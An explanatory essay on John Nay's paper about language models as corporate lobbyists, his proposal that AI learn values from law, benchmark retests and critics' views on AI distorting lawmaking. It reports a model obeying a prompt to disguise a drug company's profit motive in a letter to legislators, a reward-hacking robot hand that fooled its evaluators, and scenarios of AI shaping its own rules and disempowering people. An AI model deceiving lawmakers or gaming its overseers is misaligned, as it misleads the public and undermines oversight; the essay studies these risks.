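# John Nay's "Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists" and AI influence on lawmaking

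## Nay's idea that AI should learn human values from law

In January 2023 John J. Nay, a researcher at Stanford University, released *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, a short paper on whether AI could do part of a lobbyist's work. He gave OpenAI language models summaries of bills from the US Congress and descriptions of public companies, and asked which bills could affect which companies. When the model judged a bill relevant, it drafted a letter asking the sponsor for changes. The newer of the two models he compared did slightly better than answering "not relevant" every time, and the older one did worse. Nay concluded that AI would probably get better at lobbying as language models improved. He saw law as a record of a society's values that AI systems should learn from, and he warned that AI influence on law could damage that record.

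A large language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions and write prose. Alignment means making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Lobbying means trying to influence legislators' or regulators' decisions, often for a client or employer. AI lobbying means using AI systems to choose policy targets or write messages meant to change laws or regulations, whether or not a person directs the systems closely.

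The sponsor of a bill is the member of Congress who introduces it. Nay took his company descriptions from Form 10-K, the annual report that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires many people paid to lobby the federal government, or the firms that employ them, to register and to report their clients, the issues they work on and the money involved.

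The warning is part of a larger programme, which Nay sets out most fully in *Law Informs Code*, a long article he posted in 2022 and published in a Northwestern University law journal in April 2023. He was then a fellow at CodeX, a centre for legal informatics that Stanford's computer science department and law school run together. He had also co-founded an AI research company and its quantitative investment firm, Brooklyn Investment Group. He had earlier published a model for predicting which bills Congress would enact (2017) and written with James Daily about aligning AI through public policy (2022).

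### Why hand-written goals fail

Nay starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what one wants. He describes it in terms of reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Ideally the developer would give the system a value for every action in every state of the world, but nobody can write that list. The developer instead supplies a reward function, a formula that stands in for human preferences, and trains the system on a sample of situations. The formula omits things people care about, and most of the situations the system will encounter later aren't in the sample.

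Nay's standard example is a robot hand trained to grasp a ball. Human evaluators watched through a camera and rewarded the hand when it appeared to succeed. The system learned to hover the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. A better scoring formula might have fixed this afterwards, but experienced researchers had not foreseen the problem, even in a tightly controlled setting.

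Even simple directives are hard to translate into code. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce speed limits. When run on the same driving data, the programs issued noticeably different numbers and types of citations. Nay thinks more capable AI does not solve the problem, because it can score higher on the formula it optimises while serving the real goal less well.

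Even if an AI system is aligned with its user, the user might want something that harms other people. Nay therefore distinguishes human-AI alignment, which concerns the system and the person directing it, from society-AI alignment, which concerns everyone the system's actions affect. He looks to contracts and legal standards for help with human-AI alignment, and to public law, such as statutes and regulations, for help with society-AI alignment.

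### Rules, standards and incomplete contracts

Lawyers have worked on a version of this problem for centuries, because neither the parties to a contract nor the legislators who write a statute can foresee every situation it will have to cover. Nay takes up a comparison by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who likened the instructions given to an AI system to an incomplete contract. He argues that contracts between people work despite their gaps partly because the law fills them with standards such as "reasonable" and "material".

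A rule is a specific directive, such as "do not drive faster than 60 miles per hour," while a standard is more open, such as "drive reasonably." A rule gives more certainty about what will happen in the circumstances its author had in mind, but it can lead to bad results in others. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit might reach the hospital too late to save a passenger. The standard can cover that emergency even if nobody listed it beforehand.

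Many laws mix rules and standards. Drunk-driving laws in many US states require a finding of intoxication above a set blood-alcohol level and leave lower levels to judgement. Nay compares a pure rule to a hand-written "if-then" line of code, which needs no training data but breaks easily, and a standard to what a neural network learns from many examples. He thought language models made his programme feasible because they had begun to handle directives that no one could reduce to code.

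### Law as information

Nay calls his central idea "law as information". He treats statutes, regulations, court decisions and legal standards as evidence of what people want, and of how they communicate it when they cannot foresee the future. People usually think of law as commands with penalties attached, but Nay sets the penalties aside. He distinguishes his idea from the two usual subjects of research on AI and law, which are how to apply law to AI and how to use AI in legal work.

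Nay proposes several ways to train models on legal material. A model could first learn from large quantities of raw legal text by predicting missing words, as general language models do with text from the internet. Nay reasons that because training on mathematics papers had improved mathematical reasoning, training on law might improve legal reasoning.

A model could learn facts about the world and the values that a legislature has endorsed from statutes. It could learn how a general directive applies to particular facts from court decisions. Developers could break each decision into the situation, what someone did in it, and how the court judged the act. Reinforcement learning requires data in this form, and the court's judgment would serve as the score.

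Practising lawyers, of whom the United States has more than 1.3 million, would be another source. They could comment on a model's attempts to interpret a statute or argue from precedent. Nay argues that judging a performance is easier than giving one. He writes that he cannot do a backflip but can tell whether someone else has. AI assistants might help the lawyers evaluate work they would struggle to assess alone. Developers already trained models on ratings from ordinary people, but Nay thought those ratings rested on unsupported personal judgement and wanted to use legal judgement instead.

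To align AI with its users, contract methods and standards would mostly help specify what a user wants the system to achieve. To align it with society, public law would mostly limit the means the system may use, since public law contains more prohibitions than goals. Nay also wanted developers to prove that their systems understood the law as those systems grew more capable. The possible tests he lists include bar exams, contract analysis and identifying legislation relevant to a company. That last task is central to the lobbying paper, so his plan for measuring alignment also included a corporate lobbying exercise.

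### Why law and not ethics

Others had proposed that AI learn values from surveys, crowdsourced labels on moral situations, philosophical theories, or the views of AI developers. Nay objects that none of these sources has an authoritative way to combine many people's views into one result. No moral theory is precise enough to build from, and reasonable people disagree about which theory is right. A developer who built one into an AI system would be choosing for everyone the system affects, with no agreed procedure for revising the choice as moral views changed.

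Democratic law has such procedures. Voters choose legislators, legislatures pass and amend statutes, and courts settle disputes about what those statutes mean. Drawing on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, Nay argues that legislators have good reason to follow public attitudes, because they can lose their jobs if they defy or misread those attitudes. He considers legislation better evidence of what citizens think than opinion polls, since pollsters mostly ask about mainstream issues and the answers depend heavily on wording and sampling. Laws also show how a society weighs risks. A ban on using a phone while driving, for instance, suggests that legislators consider it seriously dangerous.

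Nay also argues that because companies want to avoid fines and their managers want to stay out of jail, they have a commercial reason to adopt AI that understands the law, even when they would not pay for AI that is merely more moral.

Nay argues that law is the most legitimate record of a society's values available for training AI. In the lobbying paper he goes further and calls it the only democratically determined one. He concedes that law partly reflects historical power and does not cover many things people value, and he would give ethics a supporting role.

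### A test of one legal standard

All of this assumes that a model can learn what a legal standard means. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, published in the same month as the lobbying paper, Nay (2023) tried to measure how well models understand fiduciary duty, the obligation of trustees, company directors, lawyers and others to act in the interests of the people they serve.

He explains the choice of standard with an imaginary AI financial adviser. Its client first asks it to maximise her wealth for retirement, and it takes enormous risks because they raise the expected return. The designers then change the goal to maximising the chance of a comfortable minimum, but another client grows rich only on paper, because she cannot sell her holdings without destroying their value. In the third version, the client keeps the revised goal and adds that the system must serve as her fiduciary.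 That requirement brings in a large body of court decisions about what fiduciaries may and may not do, which the client could never have written out herself.

Nay thinks standards suit AI particularly well. For people, rules are harder to write than standards but easier to follow, because a person acting under a standard cannot be sure what a court will later decide. He expects the reverse for AI. A model needs a lot of data and training to learn a standard, but can then apply it to situations no one has listed. He also expects the approach to keep working as AI surpasses its overseers, because judges already rule on technical disputes between parties who know far more about the subject than the judges do.

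For the test, the legal data provider Fastcase exported more than 18,000 opinions from US federal district courts and state courts, dated 2018 to 2022, that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed the duty most extensively. He then had text-davinci-003, OpenAI's newest model in the comparison, rewrite each opinion as a series of steps, each with a situation, an action, and the court's view of the action (positive, negative or unsure). In one step from a case about M&T Bank's employee retirement plan, the bank added six costly, poorly performing funds from a company it had bought, and the model labeled the court's view negative. Nay also had the model review its own output, and he dropped opinions whose results it did not confidently rate as relevant. Just over 500 remained, with a median of seven steps each.

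He then showed three models the situation and the action and asked them to predict the court's view. He scored only the steps labelled positive or negative. The two labels were about equally common, so a model that always answered "positive" would have been right about half the time.

- text-davinci-003 was right 78% of the time, and 81% of the time when it put its confidence above 50 on a 100-point scale.
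- text-davinci-002, the release just before it, scored 73%, or 76% on its more confident answers.
- curie, a smaller model from 2020, scored 27% and gave no confidence figures. Models could also answer "unsure", which was never correct on these steps, so a score could fall well below half.

Nay read the rise as a sign that models' understanding of legal standards would keep improving with their general ability. But text-davinci-003 had also written the labels, so its top score of 78% partly measures agreement with its own reading of the opinions. Nay called the results provisional and said that paralegals were checking the data. He also accepted that being a fiduciary involves much more than predicting how a court would label an act.

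### Learning from law without making it

These two works are about what AI can learn from law, while the lobbying paper is about how AI can influence it. If AI systems help to shape statutes in ways that citizens did not intend, those statutes will no longer reflect only what people wanted, and a model that later learns from them will learn partly from the output of other AI systems. Nay therefore argues that researchers should aim to build existing legal concepts and standards into AI, but that "we should stop short of AI making law."

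In *Law Informs Code*, Nay argues that only human democratic government should set legal precedent. He defines this broadly to include proposing and enacting legislation, issuing agency rules, publishing judicial opinions and systematically enforcing the law. His closing recommendations include reducing the impact of AI, regulatory capture and illegal lobbying on law-making.

A letter to a bill's sponsor is harder to classify, since it enacts nothing and a legislator can ignore it. Nay asks, but does not answer, at what point a helpful tool becomes a key input to law-making, and how Congress should amend the lobbying disclosure laws once that point is settled.

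Nay has since founded the legal AI company Norm Ai and is its chief executive. According to the invitation, he was due to moderate a panel of lawmakers, candidates and policy experts at *Governing Intelligence*, an invitation-only event that Norm Law and Norm Ai planned for April 13, 2026 at the New York Historical Society. The speakers were to include Alex Bores, Jack Schlossberg and the legal scholar Anu Bradford, and the event was to feature candidates for New York's 12th congressional district. The organisers wanted policymakers and industry leaders to learn how lawmakers were approaching AI safety, innovation and the government's role in AI.

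## The test: choosing bills and writing letters

Nay scored the models' bill choices against a set of bill-company pairs with the correct answers. He judged the letters by reading them himself, and he printed two, both about the same company and bill.

### How the system worked

For each pair, Nay gave the model the bill's official title, summary and subject headings, and the company's name and business description from its Form 10-K. Some bill summaries were too long for the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the model first wrote shorter versions and worked from those. Nay does not report how many bills needed this, or whether the shortening lost anything important.

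He then told the model that it was a lobbyist and asked whether the bill was "at least somewhat relevant" to the company, meaning that it could affect the company if it became law. This is a minimal test, since a working lobbyist would also want to know whether the bill would help or hurt the client, how much money was at stake and whether the bill had any chance of passing.

The model had to answer YES or NO, then give an explanation, then a confidence score from 0 to 100. Nay asked for the step-by-step reasoning behind the answer, but the model wrote that reasoning after the answer, so it cannot have helped produce the answer and may not describe how the model arrived at it.

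If the answer was YES, Nay's code sent the model a second prompt with the same information and instructions to write "a very persuasive letter" asking the bill's sponsor for provisions that would make the bill better for the company. The model was to sign as the company's general counsel, its chief lawyer. No human checks the answer before the letter is written, so a mistaken YES produces a letter about a bill that is irrelevant to the company.

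Nay kept the inputs small because he mainly wanted to compare models. He expected much higher accuracy from a system with more information, especially about the company. A business could add its internal records or pay to run the full text of each bill through the model.

### Results on 485 pairs

Nay compared the models with the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by always giving the most common answer, here "not relevant". On 485 pairs the results were:

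- majority baseline: 70.9%
- text-davinci-003, the newer model: 75.1%
- text-davinci-002, the older model: 52.2%

These percentages imply that about 344 pairs were irrelevant and 141 relevant. The newer model got about 364 right, only 20 more than a program that always answers NO would. The older model got about 253 right, 91 fewer than that program would.

The model's score differs from the baseline's only because of its YES answers. Each correct YES adds one right answer to the baseline's total, and each false alarm (a YES for an irrelevant bill) subtracts one. So text-davinci-003 must have given about 20 more correct YES answers than false alarms, but its accuracy does not show how many YES answers it gave in total. Nay's paper does not report missed bills and false alarms separately.

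That division matters, and balanced accuracy reflects it by averaging the share of relevant pairs judged correctly and the share of irrelevant pairs judged correctly. Guessing gives 50%, and so does always answering NO. The four ways to get 364 pairs right in the table are illustrations, not Nay's data.

| Relevant pairs found (of 141) | False alarms (of 344) | Total correct | Balanced accuracy |
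|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 364 | 57% |
| 30 | 10 | 364 | 59% |
| 100 | 80 | 364 | 74% |
| 141 | 121 | 364 | 82% |

If a lobbying firm used a system that found 30 relevant bills with 10 false alarms, most of its letters would concern bills relevant to its client, but it would miss 111 other relevant bills. With a system that found 100 relevant bills with 80 false alarms, the firm would catch most of the relevant bills, but nearly half its letters would be about irrelevant ones.

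The division also affects how easily chance could produce the 20-pair lead. If the model's YES answers were coin flips, each right half the time, 180 of them would give at least 20 more right answers than wrong ones about 8% of the time, and 40 would do so about 0.1% of the time.

Assuming that the older model always gave a clear YES or NO, it flagged far too many bills, producing about 91 more false alarms than correct YES answers. It might have found all 141 relevant pairs, with 232 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 66%. That would be higher than the newer model's balanced accuracy in the top two rows of the table. Some of the rise in accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1% may therefore come from the newer model saying YES less often, which helps when seven pairs in ten are irrelevant.

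Nay based his forecast that AI would get better at lobbying on this jump, but two successive releases from one company are weak evidence of a trend. He also had no human score on the same pairs, so it is unclear whether 75% is poor or close to what a professional lobbyist would manage from the same few paragraphs.

Nay also does not explain who made the "ground-truth labels" he scored the answers against, or by what rules. Hazy Research's *corporate_lobbying*, a web page about the dataset from a Stanford research group, adds only that someone labelled the data by hand. It does not give the number of labellers or how often they agreed. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a bill is "somewhat" relevant to a company, and the model led by just 20 pairs, so a modest number of disputable labels could widen that lead or erase it.

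### Did the model know when it was right?

Nay describes text-davinci-003 as "relatively well calibrated", meaning that its stated confidence roughly matches how often it is right. His evidence is that accuracy rose to 79% on the 433 pairs where the model stated a confidence above 90.

That is poor calibration in the usual sense. The model was wrong on about one in five of the pairs it scored above 90, while a well-calibrated model would be right on more than 90% of them. It also scored 89% of all pairs above 90, so a high score did little to identify the answers most likely to be correct.

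The confidence scores were somewhat informative. Of the 52 pairs with a confidence of 90 or lower, the model got about 22 right, or 42%. If a firm had a person review those 52 answers, the reviewer would find about 30 of the model's roughly 121 mistakes. The other 91 had confidence scores above 90, so this review would miss them.

The older model looks better by this measure, with 83% accuracy on its most confident answers. But it gave only 41 such answers, and Nay considered a filter that discards most of the output nearly useless.

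### The retest in LegalBench

Nay released the pairs and their labels so that other researchers could test their own systems. In August 2023, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, including Nay, included the relevance task in *LegalBench*, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, and ran 20 models on it. Their test set had 490 pairs, 345 irrelevant and 145 relevant.

For example, one pair labeled relevant consists of the Fly Smart Act and Alaska Air Group. The bill would generally require federal employees to fly coach on official business and would ban them from using military aircraft for official domestic travel. It could affect the airline, which sells seats to federal employees, but a model has to infer that connection because the company's description is about routes, costs and a merger.

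Guha and colleagues used balanced accuracy, since some of their tasks had very uneven answers. The three large commercial models scored:

- GPT-3.5: 59.1
- Claude-1, from Anthropic: 75.8
- GPT-4: 81.7

The other 17 were smaller models that anyone could download and run. None scored above 55.9 on this task, and many scored near 50, which a model would get by always giving the same answer.

The "GPT-3.5" in this test is text-davinci-003, the model that scored 75.1% in Nay's test. Its lower score here is not directly comparable, because balanced accuracy gives the 145 relevant pairs as much weight as the 345 irrelevant ones. Guha and colleagues also wrote their own prompt, with no worked examples, and did not ask for an explanation on tasks of this type. They list only the bill's title and summary and the company's name and description as inputs, so the model apparently did not receive the subject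 headings that Nay had supplied.

A score of 59.1 is very close to the one in the illustration with 30 relevant pairs found and 10 false alarms, and would be consistent with a model that missed most of the relevant bills. But it comes from a different prompt and a slightly different set of pairs than Nay used, so it doesn't show what kinds of errors the model made in his own run. Guha and colleagues treat all their scores as lower bounds because better prompts might raise them.

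GPT-4's result supports Nay's forecast much better than his own comparison did. GPT-4 beat its predecessor by more than 22 points on the same pairs, with the same prompt and a measure that gives no credit for always answering NO. However, the labels had been public since January 2023, and Guha and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks might have leaked into the commercial models' training data, in which case a model could have been trained on the answers.

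Models have since improved on the benchmark as a whole. In Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on October 13, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. A GPT-3.5 model on the same list scored 64.37%. The top 20 models were within three points of each other.

These are overall scores across many kinds of legal question, from spotting issues to interpreting contracts. Vals AI lists no separate score for the lobbying task, so the 88.56% can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 81.7. A model could have the highest overall score and still be weak at matching bills to companies.

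### Two letters for Alkermes

Nay illustrates the whole process with the Medicare Negotiation and Competitive Licensing Act of 2019 and Alkermes, a drug company whose two main products are Aristada, for schizophrenia, and Vivitrol, for addiction. The bill would have required the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, to negotiate prices with drug companies. If negotiations over a drug failed, the agency could have licensed competitors to make it.

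The model answered YES with a confidence of 95 and correctly explained that Alkermes sells drugs and that the bill could affect what Medicare pays for them. It then wrote a letter for Alkermes that a drug company would be very unlikely to send. The letter was "particularly supportive" of price negotiation and welcomed the licensing of competitors. The only change it requested was more incentives for drug companies to negotiate with the agency.

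Nay had asked for provisions that would benefit the company, so the model failed at the central part of the task. He accepts some of the blame because he had never given it the option of asking the sponsor to drop the bill, so he found it reasonable that the model supported the bill and asked for amendments. But he says the letter did not argue for changes suited to this company. Nobody had intended to lobby against Alkermes's likely interests, so the letter is a small example of the unplanned influence that makes Nay fear slow drift.

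He then added several sentences to the prompt, telling the model that the company generally did not want regulation or restrictions on its products and wanted to maximise profits. He asked for a letter requesting substantial changes that would increase those profits, and told the model to hide the motive: "Say that you are suggesting the changes for broader reasons".

The model's new letter still expressed full support for negotiating drug prices, but it proposed different terms. The agency would have to consider what a company spends on research, manufacturing and marketing, as well as the cost of providing the drug to patients who cannot afford it. Each of these requirements would give a company grounds to demand a higher price. The letter presented them as ways to keep prices "fair and reasonable" and to encourage research into new drugs, and it did not mention profits.

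By January 13, 2023, Nay had posted both letters and the full revised prompt in *llm-lobbyist*, the paper's public code repository (Nay, 2023). That was 11 days after the date he gives for the paper, so the revision was part of the project almost from the start.

Nay thought the new letter was closer to what he would expect from the company's lobbyist. It was, but it still contained no objection to the provision for licensing competitors. That provision could end Alkermes's exclusive right to sell a drug, and a human lobbyist for the company would probably have objected to it first.

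The improvement also depended on Nay, who noticed that the original letter was wrong, worked out what a drug company would want and wrote it into the prompt. The model had the company's own description of its business both times but did not infer from it that Alkermes would prefer higher prices. Nay also told the model to disguise self-interest as public interest, which human lobbyists do too, and it followed the instruction.

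Only Nay assessed the two letters. He did not have lobbyists or congressional staff grade them, and he did not compare them with letters written by people. He also did not send them, and both open with a placeholder where the sponsor's name should be. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether such letters persuade legislators. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner studied that question by sending AI-written letters to legislators.

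Nay thought AI could not yet do most of a lobbyist's job, though it was helping human lobbyists with a small portion of their daily tasks. He also thought campaign donations arguably had more influence than any of the reading and writing he had tested.

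## The warning: how AI lobbying could distort law and alignment

Nay expected models to outgrow mistakes like those in the first Alkermes letter. His warning is about what could happen once companies use better models widely. Nay does not set the argument out step by step, but it has four premises:

1. AI lobbying is cheap and fast, so companies have a reason to supervise it less and less.
2. Poorly supervised systems can push policy away from what citizens want, even if no system has goals of its own.
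3. Legislation is the best democratic record of what citizens value.
4. AI systems should learn what people value from that record.

If the first two claims are true, AI lobbying can harm democracy. If all four are true, it also damages the material AI systems should learn from.

Nay calls the outcome in the second premise a "slow drift". He distinguishes it from the more familiar fear that an AI system might develop its own goals and lobby for policies that threaten human existence, a danger he considers obvious and does not pursue. Better alignment between the system and its user would prevent that danger, but it might not prevent slow drift, which could happen even if every system did roughly what its user asked.

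In a post from early January 2023, Nay said flatly that only human democratic processes should make law. In the final paper, about three weeks later, he makes that claim conditional by putting "if we believe" in front of it. He still concludes that AI should not make law, so his conclusion is firmer than the reason he gives for it. He offers no argument against AI-written laws to someone who would accept them if they were better laws.

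### Would companies stop checking?

Nay points out that automation cuts costs and lets a lobbyist revise a message quickly as public opinion changes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the same point about the whole economy, where companies that insisted on strict human oversight would lose business to companies that gave AI more control. They argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any coordinated grab for power.

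Lobbying, however, gives companies an unusually good reason to keep checking what the AI writes. The first Alkermes letter would have put a drug company on record in favour of negotiated drug prices. A general counsel who signs such a letter will want to read it, and reading a few letters about an important bill takes little time.

Companies are more likely to stop checking letters when each one matters less, such as on minor bills in state legislatures and city councils. Nay thinks AI lobbying there could attract less notice and have much more effect than in Congress. In *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* (2023), a New York Times essay, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier add that AI could help lobbying firms work in every state at once. These firms tend to work in one state because law and procedure vary so much between states. The first premise is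 therefore plausible for routine lobbying but weak for the bills a company cares about most. Nay argues from incentives, as do Kulveit and colleagues, and neither work measures how much checking companies do.

### How small pushes could add up

Nay names several routes by which AI lobbying could cause law to drift: letters to regulators and members of Congress, legislators' impressions of public opinion, and deceptive messages aimed at the public. He does not explain why many separate efforts to influence law would push it in the same direction.

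Drift requires a bias that the letters share, because unrelated errors mostly cancel out. If a thousand companies' systems make such errors, some letters will be too friendly to regulation and others too hostile. Suppose each letter departs from its client's wishes by a common amount *b*, plus a random error with standard deviation *s*. Across *n* letters, the average departure is *b*, give or take about *s*/√*n*. With 10,000 letters, the random part falls to a hundredth of *s*, while *b* stays the same.

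Companies might well end up with a shared lean, because many of them would use the same few models. The first Alkermes letter shows what such a lean could look like, but it is a single letter from an old model, and a few extra sentences in the prompt changed the result. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence, citing several studies in which models expressed political views closest to the centre left. Those studies asked models for their own views, though, and a model writing for a client might behave differently. Nay could have looked for a lean by generating letters for many companies and comparing them with what the companies' own lobbyists had requested.

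Nay also measures drift against two standards, describing it first as policy that does not reflect citizens' preferences and then as policy that differs from what human lobbyists would have pursued. The Alkermes letters show that these standards can conflict. Many citizens might welcome the cheaper drugs that could make the first letter bad for the company, while the second letter serves the company better but is probably worse for anyone who pays for the drugs. A model that faithfully serves its client could therefore harm citizens more than one that drifts.

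The argument is weakest here because it depends on the model leaning away from what the public wants, and Nay gives no reason to expect that rather than a lean toward it. The best defence is probably that voters can sometimes find out who paid a human lobbyist and object, whereas nobody chose the model's lean and few people would notice it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms proposed in larger theories of gradual change, including Kulveit and colleagues' account. It identifies a shared assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Slow drift could happen without such improvement if enough people used existing models carelessly.

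### Whose wishes does the law record?

Nay bases his third premise on the expressive theory of law, which holds that laws make statements as well as control behaviour. He quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describes the Endangered Species Act as a symbol of one view of how people should relate to their environment. Sunstein adds that people often object to emissions trading because they think it makes the wrong statement about what the environment is worth.

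Richard McAdams, whose work Nay uses to argue that legislators track public attitudes, treats law more as evidence. In a 2003 article that Nay cites, McAdams and Dhammika Dharmapala connect this idea to the Condorcet jury theorem. According to the theorem, if many people judge a question independently, and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is much more likely to be right. For example, if each of 101 legislators has a 55% chance of being right, the majority has about an 84% chance.

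Nay could have used the theorem to explain how AI lobbying could distort law. The theorem depends on the legislators judging independently. If the same flood of AI-written letters misleads all 101 of them in the same way, their errors no longer cancel, and the majority might do little better than a single legislator. The resulting law would be weaker evidence of anything, even if every legislator had acted in good faith.

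US law may not follow citizens' wishes even without AI lobbying. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in 2014 with 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each change within four years, and compared the influence of middle-income Americans, Americans at the 90th income percentile, and organised interest groups. The preferences of middle-income Americans had almost no measurable effect once the researchers accounted for those of the other two groups. If they are right, a model that learns values from legislation mostly learns what affluent people and organised groups want.

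Critics think this overstates the case. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical test tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often, 53% of the time.

Gilens and Page accept that ordinary citizens and richer people often agree, but they don't count it as influence when citizens get what they want only because richer people want it too. This is compatible with Nay's argument, because a record of values has to match what citizens want but doesn't have to be caused by it. But the match is fragile and could fail on questions where companies and the public disagree.

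It is also odd to call law representative in a paper about corporate lobbying. Either lobbyists already shape statutes heavily, in which case the record was distorted before AI arrived, or they have little effect, in which case helping them write letters is not much of a threat. Nay avoids this problem by claiming only that law is the most democratic source available, as he does in the passage of *Law Informs Code* that O'Keefe and colleagues quote. Such a source can be flawed and still worth protecting. But then the argument depends on how much distortion AI would add, and Nay gives no estimate of that.

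Nay credits elections for making governments serve their citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that states need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices. They point to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to listen to voters, and law could drift away from what citizens want even if no AI system ever wrote to a legislator. Companies that profit from replacing workers would make this worse by spending some of the profit on lobbying for rules that make replacing them easier. This forecast is based on historical comparison and concerns AI that can replace people across most of the economy. If it is right, keeping AI out of lobbying would protect only a small part of what Nay wants to protect.

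### Should AI learn its values from law?

Even a perfectly democratic legislature leaves many moral questions unaddressed. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) therefore call law a "lower bound" in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on building AI systems that follow legal rules and methods. They think AI systems should meet this bound, but that meeting it is not enough. They also say a well-aligned system must refuse to carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly hurts a minority with too little political power to change it.

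A system that can recognise an unjust law needs some source of values besides law. This rules out the strongest version of Nay's fourth premise, but not the version that gives ethics a supporting role.

AI companies have mostly trained their models instead on principles they write themselves. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The original version drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that obeying the law is not among the "hard constraints" in the January 2026 version. OpenAI's Model Spec does require its models to comply with applicable laws. The training data also includes a great deal of law, but these companies do not treat it as their main guide to what people value. For now, then, a distorted statute would do limited damage to alignment, and the damage Nay fears would come mostly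 if developers took his advice to use law as that guide.

Like Nay, O'Keefe and colleagues think law is a more legitimate source of values than AI developers are. But they want AI agents to obey the law, while Nay mainly wants AI to learn from it. They say an agent should serve its user but refuse to break the law for them.

A lobbyist could gain much more from influencing agents that obey each statute than from influencing a model that learns general values from thousands of them. One bad clause will hardly affect the model, but it will change the behaviour of every agent that obeys it, and there could be millions. O'Keefe and colleagues don't discuss lobbyists, but they describe a similar problem in the courts, where a single district judge might change how all such agents interpret a law. They suggest giving these disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country.

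Even if the fourth premise is entirely wrong, the harm to democracy remains. Voters are harmed when their representative acts on a false picture of public opinion, whether or not an AI system ever learns from the resulting law.

### When AI helps write the rules for AI

The worry about alignment becomes more serious when the laws govern AI. Kolt and colleagues describe a process in which AI systems, without legitimate authority, shape the rules meant to control them. They compare it to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Kolt calls the result "dizzyingly circular" and warns of "legal disempowerment", in which people gradually lose their say over the legal system and perhaps their ability to understand it.

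This extends Nay's argument from lobbying to the drafting, interpretation and enforcement of law. Nay imagined AI lobbying lawmakers from outside, but Sanders and Schneier (2025) wrote in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that by January 2025 people inside legislatures were already using AI to write law. No legislature had to change its procedures for this, because a single legislator or assistant can use a model to draft a bill. A rule against AI lobbying would not cover legislators and assistants who use AI this way.

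Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and ensuring that people can still make the important decisions, which is close to Nay's position. In his own work, Kolt is less sure that these limits will last. He expects people and AI systems to reshape law together, and discusses proposals to give AI agents legal rights. He warns that granting such rights could backfire, as it sometimes did when corporations gained legal recognition and then used their power to shape the law.

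### A rival diagnosis: powerful people with better tools

Sanders and Schneier, writing about AI lobbying in the same weeks as Nay, blame people rather than AI. In *Defending against AI Lobbyists* (2023), they describe systems like ChatGPT as tools that have no free will and will be available mainly to the richest individuals and groups.

*How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023) explains how an AI lobbying tool might work. The main concern is microlegislation, the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small provisions that serve narrow interests. McKay studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and donations of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some lobbyists' comments had gone directly into amendments, and that an amendment was more likely to pass when the groups behind it had given money to senators on the committee.

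An AI system could speed this up in three steps. A language model would propose huge numbers of small changes to a bill and predict which ones a reader would overlook. An economic model would estimate how much each change would be worth to the client. A third model would use records of votes, donations and relationships to work out which legislators to approach and what might persuade them. People would still have to supply the money and lobby legislators in person, so Sanders and Schneier expect the technology to help those who are already powerful.

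This mechanism is much more specific than slow drift, and every step serves someone's purpose. It also fits Nay's experiment better than his theory does, because he got the more effective Alkermes letter by telling the model to seek profit and hide the motive.

The description of AI as a mere tool fit ChatGPT in early 2023, but it fits autonomous agents less well. Sanders and Schneier were also not entirely consistent about it, since in the same essay they warn that "AI hackers" with unchecked influence could dictate society's rules, including the rules for AI. That warning is similar to Nay's.

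### What each side would do

Nay wants a public debate about where to draw the line between AI as a tool and AI as a lawmaker, and disclosure rules that reflect that line. He also wants research that helps the government. He compares congressional offices to teachers trying to spot AI-written homework, except that the people writing to Congress may have more resources than the people reading. One possible defence he mentions is software that detects AI-written text, though he thinks it might work only temporarily.

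Sanders and Schneier would not rely on software to detect AI-written text. The software is unreliable, and lobbyists will edit what a model writes. Detection could also shut out constituents who use AI to express themselves or translate their letters. Sanders and Schneier argue that if a letter expresses a real person's views, it should not matter whether AI was used to write it.

Most of their proposals are older than ChatGPT. They would limit campaign contributions, require lobbyists to reveal who is paying them, and punish organisations that benefit when AI impersonates constituents. They would also make it easier for ordinary people to take part, for example with childcare at public meetings and paid leave to testify. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* also proposes narrower bills, more time between amendments and votes, and a rule that lobbyists publish within days a summary of what they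 asked for. Disclosure rules were patchy at the time. North Dakota required reports only once a year, and nine states did not make lobbyists report their pay.

These measures would be useful even if AI lobbying never materialised. They would do less about slow drift, because knowing who paid for a letter does not reveal an unintended bias. To detect that bias, researchers would need to know which model wrote the letter, which would require lobbyists to disclose their use of AI.

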